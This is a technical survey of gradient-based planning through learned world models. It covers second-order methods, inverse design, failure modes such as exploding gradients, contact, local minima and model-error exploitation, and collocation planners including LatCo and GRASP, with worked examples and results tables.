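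Selecting the action with the largest weight after optimization can make the plan miss its goal. Suppose the input $u$ in $x' = 0.9x + 0.5u$ must be either −1 or 1, the system starts at 0, and the goal is to reach 0.2 after one step. A mixture with 70 per cent of the weight on 1 has an average input of 0.4 and reaches the goal exactly, but the planner then selects 1 and the system goes to 0.5. A neural network may also predict badly for mixtures, since its training data contained only pure actions.

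### Second-order methods

Gradient descent needs many steps when the final state responds much more strongly to some combinations of actions than to others. If one combination has 100 times the effect of another, the curvature of a squared cost is 10,000 times as large along the stronger one. That curvature limits the step size, so correcting the error along the weaker combination can take thousands of steps.

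The Gauss-Newton method uses the whole matrix of these effects. Let $J_U$ be the derivative of the final state with respect to the whole plan $U$, and let $e = x_H - x_g$ be the final error, where $x_g$ is the goal state. The update is

$$\Delta U = -\left(J_U^\top J_U + \mu I\right)^{-1} J_U^\top e,$$

where the small number $\mu$ makes the inverse exist and limits the size of the step. In the example, $J_U$ is (0.405, 0.45, 0.5) and $e$ is −1. With a very small $\mu$, the first update gives actions of 0.66, 0.73 and 0.81, which reach the goal. One step is enough because the model is linear. A nonlinear model needs several, with a new $J_U$ each time. The method ignores the second derivatives of the model, so it requires only quantities that automatic differentiation can supply cheaply for a short plan.

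The iterative linear-quadratic regulator (iterative LQR) solves a similar problem one time step at a time. It approximates the dynamics around the current trajectory by the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$, approximates the cost by a quadratic function, and works backwards to find the best correction at each step. It then rolls the full nonlinear model forward with

$$u_t^{\text{new}} = u_t + \alpha k_t + K_t\left(x_t^{\text{new}} - x_t\right),$$

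where $k_t$ is a planned change and $K_t$ is a reaction to departures from the old trajectory. The planner reduces $\alpha$ if the real rollout does not lower the cost. The matrices $K_t$ are also useful during execution. If the example system arrives at its last step 0.1 too low, and large actions carry no penalty, the rule increases the last action by 0.18 and restores the end point without a new search.

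The computation grows linearly with the horizon but roughly with the cube of the state's size. The method is easy to run for a robot arm with a dozen state variables and feasible for a latent state of 192 numbers, but infeasible for one of 98,304 numbers because it has to store matrices as large as the state Jacobian. Gauss-Newton avoids those matrices when the plan is short, but building $J_U$ for 50 action numbers takes about as much computation as 50 rollouts.

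Second-order methods are therefore worth using when the state or the plan is small, the model is smooth, and its derivatives are accurate enough to support large steps. Bilinear models suit Gauss-Newton especially well. For a large image model with unreliable Jacobians, it is often safer to take many gradient steps that each need little compute.

### Training a policy through the model

The same derivatives can train a policy instead of improving one plan. Let the policy be $u_t = \pi_\theta(x_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. A change in the state now also changes the next action, so the recursion gains a term:

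$$\lambda_t = \left(A_t + B_t\frac{\partial \pi_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right)^\top \lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left(\frac{\partial \pi_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^\top B_t^\top\lambda_{t+1}.$$

For the example policy $u = \theta(1-x)$, the derivative with respect to $\theta$ at $\theta = 0$ is −2.71, the sum of the three action derivatives. A plan can change each action separately, but this policy uses the same $\theta$ for all three steps and every starting state, so training averages the gradient over many starting states.

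Stochastic value gradients extend the method to random policies and random dynamics. They treat the noise as an extra input, so the rollout is an ordinary differentiable function once the noise is fixed. One version uses recorded trajectories and infers the noise that would make the model reproduce them. It uses the model only to compute derivatives, so prediction errors do not build up along the rollout. Dreamer trains its policy on imagined rollouts in a latent world model. Its original version backpropagates the gradient of the predicted value through that model to the policy's weights.

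Once trained, a policy needs only one quick evaluation for each decision, but it reflects the task and situations of its training. A planner does its work again at every decision and can accept a new goal at once. *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) compares the two approaches on simulated control tasks after 100,000 steps of experience. Its planner, Grad-MPC, replaces CEM in PlaNet. The scores are averages with standard deviations:

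| Task | Grad-MPC | PlaNet (CEM) | Dreamer (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 470 ± 55 | 563 ± 73 | 326 ± 27 |
| Reacher | 663 ± 25 | 82 ± 174 | 314 ± 155 |
| Finger spin | 660 ± 32 | 560 ± 77 | 341 ± 70 |
| Walker | 237 ± 56 | 221 ± 43 | 277 ± 12 |
| Cheetah | 184 ± 81 | 165 ± 123 | 235 ± 137 |

Grad-MPC clearly leads on the reaching task, but its advantages over PlaNet on the walker and cheetah tasks are much smaller than the spread in scores. Each planner also collected the data used to train its model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the planner. With enough data, trained policies eventually beat Grad-MPC, which the paper attributes to local minima in the planner's search.

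### Designing shapes through a learned simulator

Allen and colleagues apply the method outside robotics, to the design of objects that guide water or air. Their variables are the parameters $\phi$ of a shape instead of a sequence of actions. Because the shape is part of the initial state, the planner continues the recursion back to $\lambda_0$ and multiplies by one more Jacobian:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \phi} = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \phi}\right)^\top\lambda_0.$$

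The model is a graph network simulator that learned to predict one step at a time. In one group of tasks, the planner bends or rotates flat tools so that they catch water, carry it along a ramp or guide it through a maze. The training scenes contained only one to four straight segments, so the curved tools were new to the model. In another group, the planner sets 625 heights in a landscape to direct a stream toward chosen places. The planner does not replan, because the shape has to work for the whole simulation.

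Allen and colleagues compared gradient descent in the learned model with CEM in the same model and CEM in the conventional simulator that produced the training data. They scored every finished design in a conventional simulator. In the tool tasks, gradient descent beat CEM in the learned model by 16 to 119 per cent. It also beat CEM in the conventional simulator by 4 to 38 per cent, so the better search more than made up for the learned model's errors. When the tool that catches water had 48 joints, these advantages grew to 155 and 127 per cent, respectively. In the landscape tasks, CEM's rewards were 30 to 85 times worse than those of gradient descent.

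CEM used 20 to 40 rollouts per step, while a gradient took about as much computation as three, so a lack of computation per step does not explain why CEM did worse. But it kept only a tenth of the candidates as elites, so it had to estimate the spread of up to 625 parameters from two to four designs. Allen and colleagues found little benefit from larger populations, but they report that test for designs with about 40 parameters. A larger population might have helped more in the full landscape. The published version, *Inverse Design for Fluid-Structure Interactions using Graph Network Simulators*, adds two other gradient-free methods, covariance matrix adaptation and Bayesian optimisation, and gradient descent strongly outperforms the sampling-based methods there too.

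In the tool tasks, designs improved as the rollout grew to about 225 steps and then began to get worse. Allen and colleagues suggest that the gradients stayed useful for this long because noise added during training made the model more stable and its gradients smoother. The method still fails when the water never touches the tool, because the gradient is then zero.

They also designed a wing profile to reduce drag while keeping its lift. A specialised aerodynamic solver found a profile with a drag coefficient of 0.01902, and gradient descent through one learned model reached 0.01919. Averaging the gradients of five models lowered this to 0.01898. The search took 21 seconds with one model and 62 with five, compared with 1,021 for the solver, although the learned models ran on a GPU and the solver on an eight-core workstation. The wing task needs only one prediction of the steady airflow, so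 it tests the accuracy of the model's derivatives but not their behaviour over a long rollout.

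## How gradient-based planning fails and how to detect it

A planner can compute every derivative correctly and still produce a useless plan. The derivatives may be so large or so small that no step size suits the whole plan, or they may be zero because the robot has not yet touched the object. Following them may also lead to a poor local optimum, or to a plan that succeeds only in the model. Much of the evidence on the first two problems comes from physics simulators with hand-written equations and no learned parts, so learning errors can't explain those failures.

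### Exploding and vanishing gradients

In the system $x' = ax + bu$, the action at step $t$ affects the final state by

$$\frac{\partial x_H}{\partial u_t} = b\,a^{H-1-t}.$$

Over 20 steps, the first action's effect on the final state is $b$ multiplied by $a^{19}$. This factor is about 2,200 if $a$ is 1.5 and about 0.000002 if $a$ is 0.5. The last action's effect is $b$ in both cases.

With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, a change of 0.001 in the first action moves the end point by about 1.1. Gradient steps must therefore be small enough for the first action, which leaves the last actions almost unchanged. Model errors grow in the same way. If the real value of $a$ is 1.51, the first action's real effect on the end point is 13 per cent larger than the model's derivative.

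With $a = 0.5$, the tiny derivative is correct if the real system also loses half its state at each step, since the first action then hardly matters. It is harmful if the model's state decays faster than the real system's. With a real coefficient of 0.9, the first action keeps 14 per cent of its effect after 20 steps, but the model's gradient is too small for the planner to adjust that action.

When the state has many components, a product of state Jacobians replaces $a^{19}$. This product can grow in some directions while shrinking in others, and the Jacobians depend on the trajectory. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) measured this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a neural-network policy. With ordinary random policy weights, many eigenvalues of the state Jacobian had magnitude greater than 1, and the gradient grew exponentially with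 the number of steps. With the same weights multiplied by 0.01, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient stayed moderate. Whether a simulator's gradients are usable can therefore depend on the actions it receives.

A planner can detect the problem by recording the size of $\lambda_t$, the derivative of the cost with respect to the state, at each step of the backward pass. The average growth per step is

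$$\left(\frac{\|\lambda_1\|}{\|\lambda_H\|}\right)^{1/(H-1)}.$$

A factor of 1.1 is harmless over five steps, but over 50 steps it multiplies the gradient by more than 100.

The median gradient across samples can miss a rare explosion. *∇Mimic* (2026) reports on training a humanoid robot's policy through a simulator with SHAC, an earlier gradient method. Every run stopped because the gradient exploded. In the runs that recorded each sample's gradient, the median and even the 99.9th percentile stayed flat until the last update, when one sample's gradient was at least two billion times the median. Limiting the size of the total gradient does not help, because it shrinks every other sample's contribution to almost nothing. A planner that optimises several starting plans together should therefore limit each plan's gradient separately.

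### Chaos

A chaotic system magnifies small differences until two nearly identical plans have unrelated outcomes. Metz and colleagues illustrate the effect on gradients with a simple cost:

$$C(x) = 0.1\sin(wx/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1.$$

The sine adds ripples to a wide bowl. Their height is always 0.1, but their slope grows with $w$. For $w = 100$ it reaches 3.2, while the bowl's slope at $x = 5$ is only 0.1. The derivative is correct at every point, but it mostly reflects the slope of the nearest ripple, so it doesn't show which direction the minimum is in.

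Ant behaves similarly. When Metz and colleagues varied the policy's weights along a random line, the cost curve was smooth for short rollouts and jagged for long ones. Averaging over the noise in the policy's actions smoothed the curve, but the variance of the sampled gradients still grew exponentially with rollout length. Averaging $N$ gradients reduces the typical error only by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so longer rollouts soon require an impractical number of samples.

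They then tried to train the Ant robot by backpropagating through 400 simulation steps, and failed despite an extensive search over training settings. Clipping large gradients did not help at any setting they tried. Cutting the backward pass into shorter segments worked, but only for a narrow range of segment lengths. With very short segments the robot learned to lunge a short distance, and with long ones it learned nothing useful. PPO, a standard method that does not use the simulator's derivatives, easily outperformed all of these. The experiments trained a policy instead of a plan, but the gradient of a plan contains the same product of state Jacobians.

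Sensitivity can also make a gradient point in the wrong direction without making it large. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of masses and springs and computed its gradient in single and double precision. The cosine between the two gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) fell to 0.79 after 80 steps and 0.48 after 320, although the costs differed by no more than about two parts in 10,000. Rounding errors in the forward rollout caused nearly all of the difference, so recomputing a gradient in double precision is a useful test for long rollouts. These errors do not always harm the search, though. In one of the paper's fitting tasks, a gradient with a median cosine of 0.51 to the exact one did not lead to a clearly worse result.

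### Contact

Suppose a gripper starts at 0, a block lies at 1, and the planner wants the block at 2. The action $u$ sets the gripper's final position, and the gripper pushes the block if it goes past 1. The cost is

$$C(u) = \left(\max(1,u) - 2\right)^2.$$

For every action below 1, the block stays where it is, so the cost is 1 and its derivative is zero. Gradient descent from $u=0$ therefore never moves. Just above 1, the derivative is about −2, and gradient descent from there reaches the goal.

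One remedy is to add Gaussian noise $w$ to the action and minimise the average cost. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2 per cent of the samples around $u=0$ reach the block, and these show the planner which way to go. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compare two ways to estimate the gradient of the average cost from $N$ samples:

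$$g_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla C(u+w_i), \qquad g_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\left[C(u+w_i) - C(u)\right]w_i}{\sigma^2}.$$

The first-order estimate $g_1$ averages derivatives of the cost. The zeroth-order estimate $g_0$ uses only cost values, and gives a positive slope if larger actions tend to have higher costs. Both are correct on average for the block, because its cost has a kink but no jump.

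A jump in the cost makes the first-order estimate $g_1$ wrong. Suppose a ball either hits a wall, with a cost of 1, or just clears it, with a cost of 0, and the change happens at $u = 0$ with $\sigma = 1$. The average cost has a slope of about −0.4 at that point, but the derivative of the original cost is zero on both sides of the jump, so every sample contributes zero. The first-order estimate is therefore zero with no variance, which makes it look completely reliable. The zeroth-order estimate is still correct on average.

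Replacing the jump with a steep ramp does not solve the problem in practice. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, its slope is −1,000, but a sample lands on it only about once in 2,500 tries. With 100 samples, the chance that they all miss it is 96 per cent, and $g_1$ is then zero again. If one sample lands on the ramp, $g_1$ is −10, which is 25 times too large. The estimate is correct on average over unlimited samples, but in any one batch it is almost always badly wrong, usually with no sign of the error. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

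Their experiments show that the choice of gradient estimate can change where the search ends as well as how fast it gets there. In one task, a ball strikes a pivoting bar and should transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The best hits land near the end of the bar, where aiming slightly farther out makes the ball miss. First-order gradients pushed the plan past the edge, and the search could not recover, while zeroth-order gradients kept the plan at a safe distance. Stiff contact also makes first-order gradients noisy. In a 200-step pushing task that modelled contact as a spring, first-order gradients did better with a spring constant of 10 and zeroth-order gradients did better with 1,000.

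Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed the bias near collisions and friction thresholds. In the stiff pushing task, however, they found that the problem was variance. Variance was also the problem in standard walking and balancing benchmarks, even after they made the contacts of two robots 10 and 50 times stiffer. On these benchmarks, the best results came from mixing the two estimates at each time step, with more weight on the one with lower variance and no check for jumps.

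For tasks that do have jumps, Onoda and colleagues offer a test that uses samples the planner already has. It trusts the first-order gradients only if

$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v \;\ge\; 2(1-c)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[C]}{\sigma^2} - 2\|\bar g\|^2,$$

where $\hat v$ is the variance of the sampled derivatives, $\bar g$ is their average, $\varepsilon_v$ allows for sampling error and $c$, which they set to 0.3, allows for costs that are not quadratic. For a quadratic cost with $c=0$ and perfect estimates, the two sides are equal. When the costs vary much more than the derivatives can account for, a jump probably lies between the samples. In the ball example, half the costs are 0 and half are 1, so their variance is 0.25. The right side is 0.35 and the left side is zero apart from the allowance, so with enough samples the test rejects the first-order gradient.

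### Whether a learned model is smoother

A neural network tends to round off the jumps and kinks in its training data. Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2024), in *PWM*, argue that this can make a learned model better for gradient-based optimisation than the real dynamics. They trained two small networks to predict how far a ball travels when thrown at a given angle toward a wall that it sticks to. One used the common ReLU activation. The other used SimNorm, which keeps groups of internal features positive and makes each group sum to 1. They then ran gradient descent from the same angle on the true function and on both networks:

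| Function | Prediction error | Gap between the result and the true optimum |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0 | 16.85 |
| ReLU network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| SimNorm network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The least accurate model gave by far the best throw. The ReLU network also smoothed the jump, but it added a local minimum that the real problem did not have, so learning a model does not by itself ensure a good optimization landscape. Thrun and colleagues had applied the same principle to pole balancing by taking gradients from a second, smoother network.

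Georgiev and colleagues also found that learned models of a chaotic double pendulum gave less noisy gradients than its true equations. A model trained on 16-step predictions kept this advantage over longer horizons than one trained on three-step predictions. On several simulated walking robots, policies trained through learned models earned more reward than those trained through the real simulator, though the method scaled poorly to the robot with the most actions.

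These results partly answer the objection about contact. A smooth model can show that moving toward an object is useful before the gripper touches it. But the smoothed optimum has to be close to the real one, and if the model is too smooth, the two may be too far apart for tasks where success depends on a few millimetres. The models in the walking experiments also kept learning from new experience, which could correct errors that the policy had begun to exploit, while a planner with a fixed model lacks this correction.

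### Local minima

Gradient descent can get stuck on a poor plan even where the derivatives are accurate and moderate. Suppose a wall stands between a robot and its goal, which is 1 metre behind the wall, and the cost is the squared distance from the robot's final position to the goal. A plan that drives straight ahead ends against the wall at a cost of 1. Ending $\delta$ metres to the side raises the cost to $1+\delta^2$. If the end of the wall is 2 metres away, the cost has to rise to 5 before the robot can get around it, so gradient descent keeps the plan that ends against the wall.

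Psenka and colleagues varied a 50-step Push-T plan along two random directions and found a jagged cost surface with many places where a search could stop. The surface depends on the model as well as the task. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained the model further and obtained a smoother surface on Push-T.

The usual sign is that the cost settles at a high value and different starting plans lead to different results. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tested this on AntMaze, in which the four-legged robot walks through a maze. They used H-JEPA, a three-level world model whose upper levels choose subgoals and whose lowest level chooses controls. Three runs of its gradient planner, differing only in their random starting plans, solved 68, 80 and 68 per cent of the same 50 tasks, but 92 per cent of the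 tasks were solved in at least one run. The planner could therefore reach most of the goals with this model, but not reliably.

Average success did not improve when Liu and colleagues increased the number of starting plans at the lowest level from 100 to 500. It was 72 per cent before and 70 per cent after. More starts improve the chance of finding a good plan, but the planner selects by predicted cost and may not choose it.

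### Model exploitation

Let $C_{\text{true}}(a)$ be the cost that a plan $a$ has when the robot executes it, and let $C_{\text{pred}}(a)$ be the model's prediction. The difference is the model's *optimism*:

$$\epsilon(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - C_{\text{pred}}(a).$$

Rearranging this and differentiating gives the direction in which the planner moves:

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla C_{\text{true}} + \nabla\epsilon.$$

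The first term improves the real outcome. The second increases the model's optimism, and the planner cannot tell them apart. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the real cost by about

$$-\eta\left(\|\nabla C_{\text{true}}\|^2 - \nabla C_{\text{true}}\cdot\nabla\epsilon\right).$$

Early in the search, the real gradient is usually large and the plan improves. The real gradient approaches zero near the best real plan, so further steps mainly follow $\nabla\epsilon$.

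If the real cost is $1+(a-1)^2$ and the model underestimates it by $0.5a$, moving from $a=0$ to $a=1$ lowers the real cost from 2 to 1 and the predicted cost from 2 to 0.5. The planner then continues to $a=1.25$, which lowers the predicted cost further, to 0.44, but raises the real cost to 1.06.

The slope of the error matters more than its size. A constant error doesn't change the gradient. An error of $0.01\sin(100a)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope can reach 1, which is enough to reverse a gradient step wherever the real cost is less steep.

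Liu and colleagues measured how optimism grows during planning in AntMaze. At each of 720 states where the planner had to choose its next actions, they saved its plan after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps, and restored the simulator to that state before executing each plan. They then measured the squared latent distance to the current subgoal from the predicted end point and from the encoded image of the place the robot actually reached. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling and reached 6.7 after 90 steps, less than a third of the real error. Optimism, the gap between the two errors, rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

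The planner minimised its cost over the full horizon, whereas this test measured only the steps the robot executes before replanning. That difference could explain some of the stall, but not why the model's prediction error on the same few steps grew so much.

A second test compared eight plans at each of 300 states. One set of plans came from eight separate gradient searches, and another came from recorded actions that began in similar situations.

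| | Gradient search | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of predicted and real error | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Model picks the best of the eight plans | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Average optimism | 17.4 | 1.9 |
| Real error of the plan that the model picks | 24.3 | 30.1 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5 per cent of the time, so the model could not rank the plans optimised against it. It could still distinguish between recorded actions. The optimised plans may also have been harder to rank because their real outcomes were more alike. Gradient search was still useful, since its plans came closer to the subgoal than the recorded actions did (last row), though the recorded actions were not chosen to reach it. Liu and colleagues use these results to justify a planner that takes only a few gradient steps from learned proposals.

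A planner can begin exploiting the model's errors at the first gradient step. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) takes a recorded action and changes it by one gradient step to bring the model's prediction closer to the recorded outcome. The model scores the changed action above the original, but executing it from the same simulator state produces a different outcome. Psenka and colleagues observed that planners that also adjust the intermediate states can find even smaller changes that mislead the model.

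### Telling the failures apart

The following checks assume that a plan has failed and that the model stays fixed.

1. Change a few actions slightly, roll the model out again and compare the change in cost with the gradient's prediction. A mismatch points to a programming error, rounding or a jump in the cost.
2. Record the size of $\lambda_t$ at each step and for each starting plan. Steady growth or decay along the backward pass indicates an exploding or vanishing gradient. For long rollouts, repeat the calculation in double precision.
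3. If the derivatives are near zero but the cost is high, try much larger changes of action. If a few of them suddenly lower the cost, the plan is on a flat region, often because the robot has not reached the object.
4. Use the model to score a plan that really succeeds, such as a demonstration. If its predicted cost is lower than that of the failed plan, the planner missed it, and a local minimum is likely once the first three checks have found nothing. If the failed plan has the lower predicted cost, suspect exploitation or a poor cost.
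5. Execute plans from several stages of the search, starting from the same state each time. Under exploitation, the predicted cost keeps falling while the real cost stalls or rises. If the encoded image of a failed outcome also has a low cost, the fault lies in the cost itself.

The fifth check needs a simulator or a very repeatable robot. Checking whether the predicted trajectory looks familiar is a poor substitute because the planner has already optimised that trajectory to look successful, as *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) points out. Trying another planner can supplement the fourth check. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts a failure as a search error if another planner avoids it with the same model, cost function and computing budget.

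Sampling-based planners don't use derivatives, so exploding gradients don't affect them. When the dynamics are chaotic, though, small prediction errors can still change how these planners rank long plans. They can cross the flat region before contact if their samples spread widely enough. In the block example, about seven of 300 samples touch the block when the standard deviation is 0.5, but usually none do when it is 0.25. Wide sampling can also help them escape some local minima, though CEM can narrow its search around a poor plan.

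Sampling-based planners such as CEM are also subject to model exploitation, because choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost favours plans that the model overrates. If 100 plans are equally good and the prediction errors are Gaussian, the chosen plan's predicted cost is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too low. With 10,000 plans, it is about 3.9 standard deviations too low. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports that larger CEM searches exploit the model's errors more once those errors are large. In one of its settings, the cost separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 when applied to the real final image, but only 0.54 when applied to the model's prediction of that image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the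 problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved.

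## Optimising intermediate states together with actions

In shooting, the first action affects the final cost only through a chain of predictions, and the gradient of the cost with respect to that action can explode or vanish along the chain. A planner can shorten the chain by choosing the intermediate states as well as the actions. For example, it might place the robot halfway to the goal at step 10 before it has found actions that lead there. The planned states need not match the model's predictions at first. The planner penalises each mismatch and adjusts states and actions together until the states match the predictions.

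### Multiple shooting and collocation

Multiple shooting divides the horizon into segments. The planner chooses each segment's starting state, rolls the model out from there, and requires the rollout to end where the next segment starts. In the unstable system $x' = 1.5x + 0.5u$, an early disturbance grows about 2,200 times over a 20-step plan. With four segments of five steps, it grows only about fivefold before its segment ends.

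Direct collocation makes every state on a time grid a variable. In its classical form, the planner requires the trajectory's rate of change to match the equations of motion at selected points. A learned model usually predicts the next state instead of a rate, so the condition becomes $x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t)$, the same as multiple shooting with one-step segments. As a penalty, it gives

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_{H-1},\;u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\|d_t\|^2, \qquad d_t = f(x_t,u_t) - x_{t+1},$$

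with $x_0$ fixed at the present state and $x_H$ at the goal. If the goal is reachable in the model, the minimum is zero, and the action sequences that attain it are the ones with which shooting reaches the goal exactly. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t} = 2B_t^\top d_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = 2A_t^\top d_t - 2d_{t-1},$$

where $L$ is the sum above, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the state and action Jacobians. There is no long product of Jacobians. The model can also make all $H$ predictions in parallel, because the planner already has a value for every state.

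In a simple example, the model is $x' = 0.9x + 0.5u$, where $u$ is the action, and the plan must go from 0 to 1 in three steps. The planned states start on a straight line, at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the actions start at zero. From the first three planned states, the model predicts 0, 0.3 and 0.6 instead of 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so all three actions immediately receive a gradient. Actions of 0.67, 0.73 and 0.8 make the predictions match the planned states.

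For linear dynamics, Psenka and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the shooting cost grows exponentially with the horizon if the actions can excite an unstable direction. The curvature of the penalty is at most $6(1+\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2)$ for any horizon. In the unstable system above, the shooting curvature over 20 steps is at least 2.4 million and the penalty's is at most 21, so gradient descent can take steps more than 100,000 times as large on the penalty.

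The instability remains, however. If the finished plan still differs from the model's prediction by 0.01 at its first step, a rollout of the same actions ends about 22 units from the goal. The planner must therefore remove nearly all of this difference or correct the plan in some other way. With five model steps and a latent state of 98,304 numbers, it must optimise almost 400,000 state variables as well as the 50 action numbers.

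A penalty can create its own local minima. For example, the planned states may pass through a wall in a single impossible transition, and small changes to the states or actions may all fail to reduce the total objective. However, collocation lets a designer impose limits directly on the states, an advantage noted in *Stochastic Multiple Shooting Trajectory Optimization via Sequential Local Policy Evaluation* (2026).

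### LatCo

Engineers had long used collocation with known equations and small states. Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*, applied it to latent states learned from images. Their planner, LatCo, maximises predicted reward $r$ while limiting the disagreement with the model:

$$\sum_t r(x_t) - \sum_t w_t\left(\|x_{t+1} - f(x_t,u_t)\|^2 - \varepsilon\right).$$

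The weights $w_t$, known as Lagrange multipliers, rise when the squared disagreement is above the small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and fall when it is below. They are low early in the search, so the planner can put the later states where the reward is high. In a task where a robot must push a thermos with a stick, the stick flies through the air by itself in an early plan. As the weights rise, the planner finds a way for the arm to move the stick.

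LatCo updates the plan with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, a damped form of Gauss-Newton. Each disagreement involves only neighbouring states, so the computation grows linearly with the horizon. Rybkin and colleagues found this method 10 to 100 times faster than gradient descent.

They tested LatCo on seven simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, with camera images as input and a reward only for completing the task. Success rates in per cent were:

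| Task | LatCo | CEM (PlaNet) | MPPI | Gradient-based shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 91 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Button | 55 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Window | 49 | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Drawer | 46 | 22 | 21 | 18 |
| Pushing | 38 | 22 | 21 | 19 |
| Thermos | 37 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hammer | 13 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Gradient-based shooting did worst on the first five tasks, so access to gradients alone does not explain LatCo's success. But each planner collected the training data for its own model, so a better planner may have ended up with a better model. For the thermos and hammer tasks, all planners began with the same recorded data, which included some successes. The thermos result has an uncertainty of ±21 points.

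LatCo had no general advantage when the reward also measured partial progress. It did best on a walking task, but gradient-based shooting did best on a reaching task and CEM did best on a running task. These results fit the explanation that LatCo helps mainly when the planner has to find a distant reward. On the button task, success fell from 55 to 38 per cent when the weights started high, which prevented the planner from exploring impossible trajectories first. It fell to 40 per cent when the weight was fixed.

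Success also depends on the initial guess for the intermediate states. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (Ziakas, Bar and Russo, 2026) takes this guess from a generated video of the task, then uses collocation to make the states consistent with a world model. On Push-T problems 25 commands long, the planner succeeded 68 per cent of the time without a video. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time with a video of an expert's solution, but 56 per cent, worse than with no video, when the video came from an off-the-shelf generator. With videos from a generator fine-tuned on the task, success was 82 per cent, but it fell to 12 per cent when the planner kept the video's states fixed and optimised only the actions.

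*Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also uses generated future states as a guide, but it optimises only the actions and computes the resulting states by rolling out the model. Its plans are therefore always consistent with the model, but gradients must pass through a long chain of model steps.

### How a planner can exploit the state input

A planner that can choose states as well as actions has a new way to exploit the model. Psenka and colleagues showed this with three states far from a goal. They set the action to zero and moved each state a small step along the gradient that brought the model's next prediction closer to the goal. The altered states were close to the originals, yet the model predicted that each would reach the goal in one step with zero action.

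For example, suppose a state has two numbers, $p$ and $q$, where $q$ is always 0 in the training data and the true rule is $p' = p + u$. The model $p' = p + u + 100q$ also fits the training data perfectly. To move $p$ from 0 to 10, a planner can leave the action at zero and set $q$ to 0.1 in an intermediate state. This raises the squared error between that state and the model's prediction of it by 0.01, but lowers the squared error at the next step from 100 to 0.

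*Gradient-based planning for world models at longer horizons* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the tiny changes that make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Real latent states occupy a small part of the latent space, and training does little to control how the model responds to changes that move a state outside that part. Actions have few components, and the training data usually cover them well, so the derivative with respect to the action should be more reliable. In the example, it is correct. The argument is weaker for models trained on demonstrations, where each situation may appear with only one kind of action.

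### GRASP

Psenka and colleagues designed GRASP, short for Gradient RelAxed Stochastic Planner, around this difference. They released it in February 2026 and presented it that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). GRASP uses the objective

$$L = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\|f(\bar x_t,u_t)-x_{t+1}\|^2 + \gamma\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\|f(\bar x_t,u_t)-x_g\|^2,$$

where $x_g$ is the encoded goal and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second sum. The bar means that the planner treats $x_t$ as a constant when it differentiates the model. It can change a state to match the preceding prediction, but it cannot alter the state to manipulate the next one.

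Stopping this gradient also stops information about the goal from reaching earlier steps. In the system $x' = 0.9x + 0.5u$, suppose the goal is 1 and all planned states before it are 0. With the first sum alone, only the last action receives a gradient, so the planned states stay at 0 and the last action is optimised to reach 1 in a single step. The second sum corrects this by giving every action a gradient that moves its predicted state toward the goal.

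That term favours heading straight for the goal, however. In a linear system, the search without noise settles on exactly such a plan. GRASP therefore adds Gaussian noise $\xi_t$ to the intermediate states:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t - 2\eta\left(x_t - f(x_{t-1},u_{t-1})\right) + \sigma\xi_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ the noise level. The noise can move a state to the other side of an obstacle, and the actions then adjust to follow it. The first part of the update keeps pulling each state back toward the prediction from the state before it. If that prediction stays fixed, the state settles into a Gaussian spread with variance $\sigma^2/[4\eta(1-\eta)]$, so the noise does not build up over the horizon as it can in a rollout.

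The complete algorithm is:

1. Encode the present image and the goal image.
2. Set all actions to zero and place the intermediate states on a straight line between the two encodings, with some noise.
3. Compute the model's prediction from every planned state in parallel.
4. Take a gradient step on the actions, move each intermediate state toward its preceding prediction, and add noise to it.
5. After every 100 such updates, roll out the actions from the real starting state and take 25 ordinary gradient steps on the final distance to the goal.
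6. Repeat from step 3 until the search ends, then return the actions.

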